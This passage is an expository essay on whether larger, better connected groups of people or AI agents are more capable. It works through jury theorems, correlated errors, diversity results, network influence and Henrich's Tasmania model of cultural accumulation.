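# Does connecting more minds produce more intelligence? Collective intelligence and returns to scale in societies and AI systems

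## What the claim says and how to measure it

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group to solve problems that its members could not solve as well, or at all, on their own. Biologists study it in ant colonies and fish shoals, psychologists in teams and committees, and computer scientists in groups of cooperating AI programs. Much of this research bears on the broader claim that a larger and better connected population is collectively more capable than a small or scattered one. If that holds for machines as well as people, a society of AI systems might become far more intelligent than any of its members. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next leap in intelligence to come from such societies rather than from one giant mind.

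Collective capability is what a group can do as a unit. A "more capable" group might judge more accurately, find a better solution, retain more skills, produce more or finish sooner, so the claim is hard to assess until someone specifies which of these they are measuring. Interconnectedness is how many others each member can learn from or communicate with, and how easily.

### Three forms of the claim

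The weak form of the claim is that a group can do something that no member can do alone. The encyclopedia entry *Collective Intelligence* (Krause, 2026) includes this in its definition, in which individuals gather information at least partly independently, process it through social interaction, and arrive at a solution in a way that an isolated individual could not. A single example, such as a large hospital, is enough to establish the weak form, because no doctor can treat every illness that the hospital treats.

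The middle form says that capability rises with size and connection. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, make this claim about human culture: "Larger and more interconnected populations generate more, and more rapid, cumulative cultural evolution." Cumulative culture is knowledge that people improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Testing the middle form requires comparing groups of different sizes, or with different amounts of contact between members, while keeping the task and the quality of the members the same. Examples of successful groups, however many, cannot settle it because they don't provide this comparison.

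The strong form of the claim can mean that a group's capability grows faster than its membership, so that twice the members achieve more than twice as much, or that capability grows without limit. Neither implies the other. Capability can grow without limit even if each new member adds less than the last, and it can grow faster than membership for a while and then stall. We can test for faster-than-proportional growth by measuring capability over a range of group sizes. Unlimited growth extends beyond any range anyone has observed, so the case for it also needs an explanation of what causes the growth and a reason to think that cause will keep operating as the group gets larger.

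Small-group experiments from the last century support some of these forms without supporting others. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys several of them. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play "twenty questions". The groups beat the individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs, which supports the weak form but not the middle one. In 1924 Gordon averaged people's estimates of an object's weight and found that larger groups were more accurate, so the middle form also held on that task. According to Krause, collective performance usually improves quickly as a group grows, and theory predicts that it then levels off. Where that happens, the middle form is right only until performance levels off, and the strong form is wrong.

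Whether even the weak form holds depends on what the group is compared with. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) describes the core puzzle of the field as whether a group's judgment will outperform a smart individual, or a computer, reasoning alone. That is a harder test than beating the average member. A third comparison is with the same number of people working separately. In Shaw's 1932 experiment, also in the AI Impacts survey, groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than individuals did. But if each person has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of four people working separately solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. In that case, only a group success rate above 76 per cent would show that talking to each other helped.

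### Where the idea came from

Krause traces the idea to Aristotle's *Politics*, which suggested that many people together might decide better than a few highly qualified ones. Francis Galton gave an early demonstration in 1907, using about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox.

Some twentieth-century writers went further and imagined humanity as a whole becoming something like a single mind. The novelist Wells (1938), in *World Brain*, called for a world encyclopaedia and a coordinated system of education to replace the "unco-ordinated ganglia" of separate universities, research institutions and national school systems. Wells thought the world had plenty of fine minds, but that they were too dispersed, and too poorly connected to ordinary people, to influence events. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a sphere of reason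 surrounding the planet, and later writers described the internet as a global brain. The related idea of a hive mind comes from ants and bees, whose colonies can choose a nest site or find a short path to food without any member directing the search. None of these ideas included a way to measure how much intelligence an extra mind or link would add.

Researchers who study human evolution made the idea more testable. Muthukrishna and Henrich call a society a "collective brain", meaning a population whose social learning generates and stores innovations. They argue that new techniques arise through luck, small improvements and the recombination of existing ideas, and that selective copying spreads the ones that work. They reject the view that inventions come from rare geniuses, and argue that an innovation no more depends on a particular inventor than a thought depends on a particular neuron.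 As evidence, they note that explorers without local knowledge often failed to survive in unfamiliar environments, despite their large brains. They think the rate of innovation depends on sociality (the size and interconnectedness of the population), on how faithfully people copy one another, and on how much variety there is to copy from. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* keeps the same three influences and adds that learners can improve a technique without understanding why it works. This is the most developed theory for the middle form of the claim, and it treats population size as one influence among several. The models behind it specify conditions under which skill accumulates.

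The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to advanced AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguishes a system that thinks faster than humans, a system that thinks better, and a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* lists the two ways he saw of improving a collective, adding more intellects or organising them better, and notes that collectives do best on tasks that people can split into parts and work on at the same time. Bostrom set the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century. He wrote that humanity's collective intelligence had already grown by very large factors, and that present-day humanity might come close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene. The term is awkward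 to use because whether a system counts depends on the date of the comparison, and because the definition doesn't specify how many members a system would need or how they would have to be organised.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds that societies crossed this threshold long ago. The abstract of his Harvard talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), names religions, corporations, markets and democracies as the real superintelligences. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, his reason is that they all have capabilities that humans lack on their own. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, accepted that companies and the scientific community perform tasks beyond any individual, but denied that they are superintelligences. He argued that they are not intellects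 and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "superintelligence". Bostrom's 1998 definition requires superiority in practically every field, while Weyl asks whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information according to an internal logic. A corporation can therefore meet Weyl's criteria without meeting Bostrom's. Both accept the weak form of the claim, but Weyl's examples do not by themselves show that a larger corporation or democracy is more intelligent.

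When Weyl discusses connection, he stresses common knowledge, meaning things that people know, know that others know, and so on. The Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social* describes a later lecture in which he argued that when people misjudge what others believe, society can become less able to act together even while each person is well informed. If he is right, a network can carry more messages every year and still leave the group worse at coordinating.

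### One group, several measures

Three examples from AI Impacts show how much the choice of measure matters. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, a hospital can perform more kinds of procedure than anyone who works there, and a trivia team may answer more questions correctly than its best player. The therapists increase their output, but nothing in the example improves any patient's treatment, and they would see as many patients if they had never met. Of the three gains, theirs scales most reliably but has the weakest claim to be called intelligence.

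A group can also gain on one measure while losing on another. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked individuals and interacting groups to assign students to rooms, trying to give each student a room he or she valued while respecting rules about who could not live together or next door. The researchers made the task more complex only by adding students, rooms and rules. On complex versions, but not simple ones, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. According to the Computational Social Science Lab's summary of the study, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, solution quality fell as the tasks grew more complex, but the gain in speed more than made up for it. The result therefore supports giving a complex problem to a group when someone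 needs a workable answer soon, but not when they care only about the answer's quality.

Large organisations often show the reverse pattern, doing better work but reacting more slowly. Krause notes that bigger groups tend to take longer to make decisions. Larger fish shoals are better at finding the darker parts of a tank, but this advantage probably shrinks when conditions change quickly, because groups respond slowly. The kind of task also matters. In Thorndike's 1938 study, also in the AI Impacts survey, groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

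The same group can have quite different returns to scale on two measures. Suppose each member independently produces one solution, whose score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The number of solutions grows in proportion to the number of members, N. The expected score of the best solution is N/(N + 1), which is 0.50 for one person, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Going from one member to a hundred multiplies the output by 100 but does not quite double the expected score of the best solution, and someone still has to read all hundred solutions to find it.

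### More members, more links or better members

A population can become more capable by gaining members, by gaining links between existing members, as Wells wanted, or by improving each member through education, better tools or, for machines, a better model. The slogan that more minds mean more intelligence conflates these three changes.

One of these changes cannot always replace another. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. Nobody has run that experiment, and a defender of the collective brain would reply that Einstein built on many other people's ideas. Still, the example suggests that on some tasks, adding members might never make up for their limited individual ability. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point about speed. A person who thought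 ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

Members and links are also easy to confuse, because adding people to a group usually changes both. Ten people who all talk to one another form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If the group of twenty does better, the cause may be the ten extra people or the 145 extra links. An experimenter can separate the two by holding the number of contacts per person fixed while the group grows, or by changing the links within a group of constant size. Researchers can't control these variables in history. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that collective brains also make their individual members more innovative, so population, contact and individual ability have tended to rise together over the long run, which makes their effects hard to separate.

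The separation is simpler in software because an engineer can add copies of a model, open or close channels between them, or replace the underlying model in every copy, each without changing the other two. *Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) broadly defines an agent as an autonomous entity that acts appropriately in response to what it senses. In current AI, the word usually means a language model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. A multi-agent system is several agents that communicate, so a thousand copies of a model answering a thousand unrelated questions are not one, any more than the ten therapists are a team. In a multi-agent system, one agent might divide a job into parts, pass them to others and merge the results. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) treats this splitting of complex tasks into subtasks as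 a basic feature of agentic systems.

### The scaling exponent

Returns to scale describe how a group's total output changes when its membership is multiplied. The usual way to express them is a power law,

Y = c · Nᵇ

where Y is total output, N is the number of members, c is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. Doubling N multiplies output by 2ᵇ. Output per member is proportional to Nᵇ⁻¹, so it rises with size when b is above 1, stays level at 1 and falls below 1. The differences look modest for one doubling and become very large over a thousandfold increase:

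| Scaling exponent b | Total output, N doubled | Total output, N × 10 | Total output, N × 1,000 | Output per member, N × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 3.16 | × 31.6 | × 0.03 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 1,000 | × 1 |
| 1.15 | × 2.22 | × 14.1 | × 2,818 | × 2.82 |

For output, the middle form of the claim requires only that b be above 0, while the disproportionate version of the strong form requires b above 1. If people work independently, b is exactly 1. A group with b = 0.5 produces more as it grows, without limit, but its members would produce more in total by working separately.

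Two observations are enough for a rough estimate of b. If 10 people write 100 reports a year and 40 people write 300, then b is log(300/100) divided by log(40/10), or about 0.79. With many groups, researchers plot the logarithm of output against the logarithm of size and estimate b as the slope. The slope measures differences between groups of different sizes, so it equals the effect of adding members only if the groups are otherwise alike. But large groups often attract more capable people, own better equipment or have denser networks of contacts.

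An exponent also applies only to the range of group sizes over which it was measured. If a group of N members produces N/(1 + N/1,000), its output stays below 1,000 however many members join. Between 10 and 20 members, the exponent is about 0.99, so growth looks proportional, with no sign of the ceiling. Between 10,000 and 20,000 members, it is about 0.07.

A power law is the wrong tool for some kinds of capability, such as accuracy. A group that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly cannot double its accuracy, whatever its size. It is more useful to measure how fast accuracy approaches its ceiling as the group grows, and whether that ceiling is 100 per cent or well below it.

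## Pooling many judgments

The simplest way to use a larger group is to ask every member the same question and combine their answers, by majority vote if there are two options or by averaging if the answer is a number. Nobody has to teach, persuade or manage anyone else. The capability measured here is accuracy, and how much it rises with group size depends on how accurate the members are and whether they make the same mistakes.

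### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how the reliability of a majority depends on its size. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, assumes a choice between two options, one of them correct. Every member has the same probability p of voting for the correct one, and p is above one half. Members are also independent, so learning that one of them voted correctly gives no clue about the next. Under these assumptions the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of members, N, and approaches 1. (N is odd, to avoid ties.)

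Take three members who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, already better than any member. For larger groups the calculation is the same, adding up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the members are right:

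| Each member is right | Majority of 1 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 51% of the time | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The theorem reverses in the last row, where members are right less than half the time. Each added member makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so the best group is a single person. In the middle row, members are right only slightly more than half the time, and the majority's accuracy rises so slowly that it takes about 10,000 of them to reach 98 per cent.

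The threshold of one half applies only to choices between two options. The Stanford entry describes List and Goodin's (2001) extension to votes among several options, where the most popular option wins. Members then only need to be more likely to pick the correct option than any other single option, so a large group can choose correctly even if most of its members don't.

Unequal ability is a bigger problem. Suppose one member is right 90 per cent of the time and two newcomers are right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the three is right about 79 per cent of the time, so the expert does better alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in ability the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. Adding members helps reliably only if the new ones are about as good as the old.

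### Shared errors and effective group size

Real groups violate the independence assumption most often. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make them independent, because they may have heard the same witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated courtroom. If the witness lied convincingly, many of them will make the same mistake.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far members are right and wrong on the same questions. For numerical estimates, its effect is easy to derive. Suppose each estimate has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

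σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With independent members, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/N. The effective group size, N_eff, is the number of independent members whose average would be as precise as that of the actual group. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the expression above gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and can never exceed it.

| Error correlation ρ | N_eff of 10 members | N_eff of 100 members | N_eff of 10,000 members | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
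|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Even when the correlation between members' errors is only 0.1, the ten-thousandth member contributes almost nothing. A crowd of any size can then be no more accurate than 10 independent members, but reducing the correlation to 0.05 would raise that ceiling to 20. The same arithmetic applies to a crowd of AI agents, whose errors may be strongly correlated if they all run on one model.

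For votes, N_eff is only a rough guide, because a majority's accuracy depends on how errors cluster as well as on ρ. Suppose the shared evidence is sound on three quarters of questions, where each member is right 70 per cent of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30 per cent of the time. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of 11 is right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if errors were independent, and a majority of 101 is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 98. Larger groups stay at 75 per cent because they are right on nearly all the questions where the evidence is sound and wrong on nearly all the others. The correlation in this example is 0.125, so N_eff cannot exceed 8.

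Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general version of this result. If evidence is helpful more often than it is misleading, large crowds are more reliable than small groups but remain fallible. This fits the middle form of the claim, that capability rises with size, but unlike Condorcet's version, it places a limit on the gain. A group can raise the limit by collecting new evidence. For example, doctors can each run a separate test on a patient instead of all interpreting the same scan. Their accuracy is still limited if something in the patient's body distorts every test.

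### Averages and the diversity identity

Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between people. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime. The students' pooled first estimates were too low on all six, by 12 to 55 per cent. If students like these share a tendency to guess low, asking more of them would make the average vary less, but it would still be too low.

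Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised an equation that relates the error of an average to the errors of the people behind it. If sᵢ is member i's estimate, c is the average estimate and θ is the true value, then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120. Their average is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Each guess is 15 away from the group's average, so the diversity is 225, and 250 − 225 = 25.

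Adding diversity does not necessarily make a group's average more accurate. The two terms on the right depend on the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other. If the second person guesses 150 instead of 120, diversity rises from 225 to 900, but the average individual error rises from 250 to 1,300 and the group's error from 25 to 400. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) criticises a lecture in which Page said that a crowd needs low diversity to go badly wrong. The group in this example has a large error despite its high diversity.

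The identity guarantees that the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, but this guarantee is weak because a few wild guesses can make that average enormous. When Lorenz and colleagues asked for the population density of Switzerland, the median first estimate was 130 people per square kilometre and the ordinary average was 2,644, while the true figure was 184. Across all six questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21 per cent of cases. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so gives huge guesses less influence, was closer in 77 per cent. The gain from pooling can therefore depend as much on the averaging method as on the number of people.

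### Can diverse problem solvers beat the ablest?

A bolder claim is that a diverse group can outperform a group of individually better people. Hong and Page (2004) argued for it with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In their model, each problem solver starts from some solution, looks for improvements by a fixed rule and stops when the rule finds none. Another member then continues from that point, and the team stops only when no member can improve the solution. An example from Romaniega shows how a varied team can do better than copies of the best solver. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are in rising order of value. One solver can move from a to b and from c to d. Another can only move from b to c. The first is better on average, but a thousand copies of it, starting from a, will all stop at b. If the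 two solvers take turns, they reach d from any starting point.

Hong and Page's simulation placed 2,000 solutions around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver searched the circle by trying three step lengths in order, such as 1, 4 and 11. With steps of up to 12 places, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, while teams of ten solvers picked at random averaged 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers tended to use similar step lengths and so got stuck in the same places.

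The theorem makes four main assumptions: solvers never make a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, some solver can improve any solution short of the best, and one solver is better on average than every other. Under these assumptions, a randomly drawn team will beat an equally large team of the best performers if the pool and the team are large enough.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because a solver may then move between them without improving anything. The corrected proof draws so many copies of each solver that the "best" team is all copies of one solver, while the random team almost certainly includes every type. With six types, for example, it might compare 50 random draws with the best 50 out of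 10,000 draws. The random team wins because it contains the best solver plus some help, and because the model assumes that extra copies are useless. Thompson pointed out that this has little bearing on hiring, since employers cannot clone applicants and extra workers with the same skills can still help, as when ten people paint different walls of a house.

She also reproduced the simulation's result, but argued that it showed the benefit of randomness rather than diversity. Teams she built to score as high as possible on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than the median random team.

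Kuehn replied in 2017 and the philosopher Daniel Singer in 2019. Singer defended the original interpretation, arguing that diversity can still explain why randomly assembled teams do well and that the dispute is about how to measure it. His argument has some merit, because Hong and Page's measure treats the rules (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both use the same three steps. With steps of up to 20, a team of ten could get the maximum diversity score while using only ten different step lengths, whereas ten random solvers would use about 16. Thompson's test is therefore stronger evidence against that measure of diversity than against diversity as an explanation.

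Her point about the theorem is harder to answer. Romaniega strengthened it by proving a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from somewhat different assumptions, including that members may disagree and that one of them sometimes makes things worse. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication and analysis, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when. Ability also had little chance to matter in the simulation, because the values were scattered randomly and left no pattern for an expert to learn. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Hong and Page's work still supports the modest point that a member's value to a team depends on what the others already do. They noted that their model leaves out learning and the difficulty of communicating with people who think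 differently.

### Should members see one another's answers?

If pooling depends on members making different mistakes, letting them compare answers might make the pooled answer less accurate. To test this, Lorenz and colleagues put their students in groups of 12 and had each student answer every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the condition. They were paid for accuracy but not for agreeing.

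When students saw others' answers, their estimates converged sharply, but the pooled estimate did not get worse. If anything, its error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, though the fall was not significant. The diversity identity implies that the students' average squared error also fell, since diversity shrank while the group's error barely changed. The groups mainly lost the warning that a wide spread of answers gives. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which would have made it harder for an outsider consulting the group to locate, and the students became more confident.

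Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They randomly assigned people making numerical estimates to a decentralised network (where everyone has the same number of contacts), a centralised network (where a few people have far more than the rest) or a control condition. Exchange in decentralised networks made both individual estimates and the group's average more accurate, while exchange in centralised networks reduced accuracy. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* also reports that decentralised networks improved the group's average.

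Becker and colleagues' explanation is that people with accurate estimates tend to revise them less. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 100 and 160, an average of 130. If both move halfway to the average, they end at 115 and 145, which are less diverse but still average 130. If only the less accurate person moves, the average falls to 122.5. In a centralised network, by contrast, everyone moves towards the estimates of a few prominent people, so the errors of those few spread to the whole group.

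Centralisation cannot fully explain why the two studies differ, because Lorenz and colleagues' groups were not centralised either. Each student's estimate was equally visible, or counted equally in the average. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers judged success. Lorenz and colleagues emphasised the loss of diversity and the rise in confidence, while Becker and colleagues emphasised the accuracy of the average. Lorenz and colleagues also had only 24 groups' answers in each condition, so a small improvement could easily have missed statistical significance.

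The initial estimates matter too. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models people as particles drawn towards one another's opinions, argues that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group was to begin with. Centola describes centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. The Swiss population question suggests why. The ordinary average of the guesses was 2,644 and the true value was 184, so a group that copied one typical member would have done much better than one that averaged everybody's guesses.

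In these experiments, participants exchanged numbers rather than reasons. In real deliberation, people also share evidence. According to the Stanford entry, this should usually make each member more competent but also make their judgments more alike. Whether discussion helps depends on which effect is larger. Collecting private estimates before the discussion records how much people initially disagreed.

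### What pooling cannot do

An average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, and a vote can only select an option that someone has proposed, however many people take part. Pooling can also discard a correct answer the group already has. If one member in a hundred knows the solution and the other ninety-nine share a misconception, the majority will choose the misconception, and so will the majority of a group ten times larger with the same mix. To reach an answer that nobody started with, members have to build on one another's partial work, as Hong and Page's solvers do when one starts where another got stuck.

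## Population size and the accumulation of skill

People also build on one another's work across generations. A girl learns to weave a fishing net from an adult, gets some of it wrong, perhaps improves a knot by accident, and later teaches her own version. Skill here means how good a population's best techniques are and whether it keeps them. A larger population has more learners, so there is a better chance that one will outdo the teacher. The collective-brain hypothesis rests largely on this advantage.

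### How copying can raise or lower skill

Henrich (2004) modeled this idea in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most fall short, most commonly by an amount α, but results vary with a spread σ, so some learners do much worse and a few do better than the teacher. Henrich described the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Because of that tail, the average copy is a little better than the most common one, and falls short of the teacher by α − 0.577σ.

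The best of the N learners then becomes the teacher of the next generation. Among N draws from a Gumbel distribution, the expected best lies σ(0.577 + ln N) above the commonest result, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since the commonest result is α below the old teacher, the new teacher's skill differs from the old one's by

−α + σ(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill changes by the same amount, because learners always scatter around their teacher in the same way. Skill therefore accumulates only if N is above a critical size,

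N* = exp(α/σ − 0.577)

Suppose the best net-maker scores 100 on some scale, α is 7 and σ is 1. The typical learner reaches 93, and only about one in 1,100 surpasses the teacher. With 100 learners, the best scores 98.2 on average, and after ten generations the best net-maker scores about 82. With 1,000 learners, the best scores 100.5 on average, and after ten generations the best net-maker scores about 105.

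The ratio α/σ measures how hard a skill is to copy. The table gives the critical size for four levels of difficulty, and the change in skill per generation in units of σ:

| Difficulty, α/σ | Critical size N* | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +0.18 | +2.48 | +4.79 | +9.39 |
| 7 | 616 | −1.82 | +0.48 | +2.79 | +7.39 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −2.82 | −0.52 | +1.79 | +6.39 |
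| 9 | 4,550 | −3.82 | −1.52 | +0.79 | +5.39 |

If a population shrinks from 10,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps improving at a skill of difficulty 7, though more slowly, but starts to lose a skill of difficulty 8. A population can therefore get better at simpler skills while losing more complex ones.

The gain from extra people is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in N adds 2.3σ to the change per generation. Going from 100 to 1,000 learners adds as much as going from 100,000 to a million, although the second increase takes 900,000 extra learners rather than 900.

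It is more plausible that α rises as a technique becomes more elaborate, until copying losses cancel the gains, than that α stays fixed, which would let any population above the critical size improve at a steady rate forever. At that balance, the hardest skill that N learners can sustain has a difficulty of 0.577 + ln N. This is about 7.5 for a thousand learners and 14.4 for a million, so the population a thousand times larger can sustain skills roughly twice as hard to copy. On this scale, the scaling exponent is only about 0.13 at N = 1,000 and keeps falling as N grows. However, a skill that is twice as hard to copy may be much more than twice as valuable to the people who have it.

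### Fidelity, variety and contact

Of Muthukrishna and Henrich's three influences on innovation, sociality corresponds to N in the model, transmission fidelity to a low α, and variety to a high σ. Reducing α/σ from 8 to 7, for example by cutting α by an eighth, does as much for a skill as multiplying the population by 2.7. Muthukrishna and Henrich list longer childhoods, better teachers and the invention of writing among the things that improve fidelity. People can also make techniques easier to copy by simplifying the steps.

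Variety also helps, even though most deviations from a good technique make it worse. A population with a high σ produces more failures, but it benefits overall because learners ignore them and copy the rare improvement. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that across 68 countries, those where people's values and beliefs varied more also had more innovation, although this correlation doesn't show which causes which.

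N is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be much larger or smaller than the number who live in one place. On four islands with 250 learners each and no contact between them, a skill of difficulty 7 declines by 0.9σ per generation. If learners on all four islands could study the best of the 1,000, the same skill would improve by about 0.5σ per generation with no increase in population. In their 2020 review, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, Derex and Mesoudi report estimates that hunter-gatherers interact with more than 300 adults of their own sex over a lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with about 20 other males.

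Researchers call this number the effective population size, but they don't all define it the same way. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* uses the geneticists' definition, which is based on how quickly a population loses variants by chance. On that measure, a population where many people copy one person has a small effective size. In Henrich's model everyone copies one person, yet a large population still has the advantage because it has more potential teachers. The effective-size paper also found that migration, as its model defined it, did not raise effective size. Contact also has a drawback that Henrich's model leaves out. Experiments that vary who is linked to whom suggest that very dense contact can make everyone's techniques alike.

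The logarithm also depends on the simplifying assumption that people improve one skill at a time. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that invent separately and then combine what they know when people migrate between them. In that model, the number of techniques grows as a polynomial in N, so a small increase in population can have a disproportionate effect. This happens because the number of possible pairs of ideas, like the number of pairs of people, grows much faster than the number of individual members. How much of this growth a real society would get depends on how many of those pairs are useful and how many ideas people can remember. Henrich's copying process cannot produce faster-than-proportional returns, so any argument for them from cultural evolution needs recombination.

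### Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Aboriginal Tasmanians whom Europeans met in the eighteenth century had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

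The archaeological record suggests that some of the difference arose after the separation. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and 15 for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became finer over the same period. The model predicts this mixture of loss and improvement when N falls. Henrich estimated N at roughly 800 by starting from a population of about 4,000 and excluding children, older people and the sex that did not practise a given craft. In the model, 800 learners could sustain skills up to a difficulty of about 7.3. But Henrich had no measurements of α or σ for any Tasmanian craft, so the model shows how isolation could have caused losses but does not predict which skills would be lost.

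Others have attributed the Tasmanians' simple tool kit to the climate, arguing that people in a cold maritime environment with plenty of seals had little use for nets or fitted clothing. In response, Henrich compared them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder place on similar food but had bows, barbed harpoons, seal nets, sewn capes and bark canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. By contrast, about 5,500 Tiwi lived on two tropical islands off northern Australia and had little to do with the mainland. In the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt's comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting technology.

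In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute that Tasmanians lost anything complex. They argue that archaeologists can show the abandonment of only one kind of artefact, the bone point, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Yet Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. If isolation had caused them to lose the hardest skills first, these should have disappeared before bone points did. Part of the disagreement is about what the objects were like, since Henrich describes the same boats as crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming.

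The evidence on fishing is equally contested. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which Henrich took to mean that people stopped fishing. The archaeologist Everett Bassett proposed that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replied that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that a maritime people who never took up fishing would be just as puzzling as one that gave it up. That may be so, but it changes the claim from a decline in skill to a limit on what an isolated population could accumulate. The Tasmanian record supports the limit better, because a decline requires that the population once had the skill.

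### Comparing tool kits across societies

Researchers have compared many societies because one island cannot show whether population size matters in general. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) studied the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. Islands suit the question because the sea makes it easier to separate populations and judge how much contact they have with each other. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Kline and Boyd scored complexity by counting working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited bamboo crab trap scored 16. The islands with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools, and Muthukrishna and Henrich report that isolation from other islands had a similar effect. With only ten cases, a few islands can strongly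 influence the result. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that neither these data nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model.

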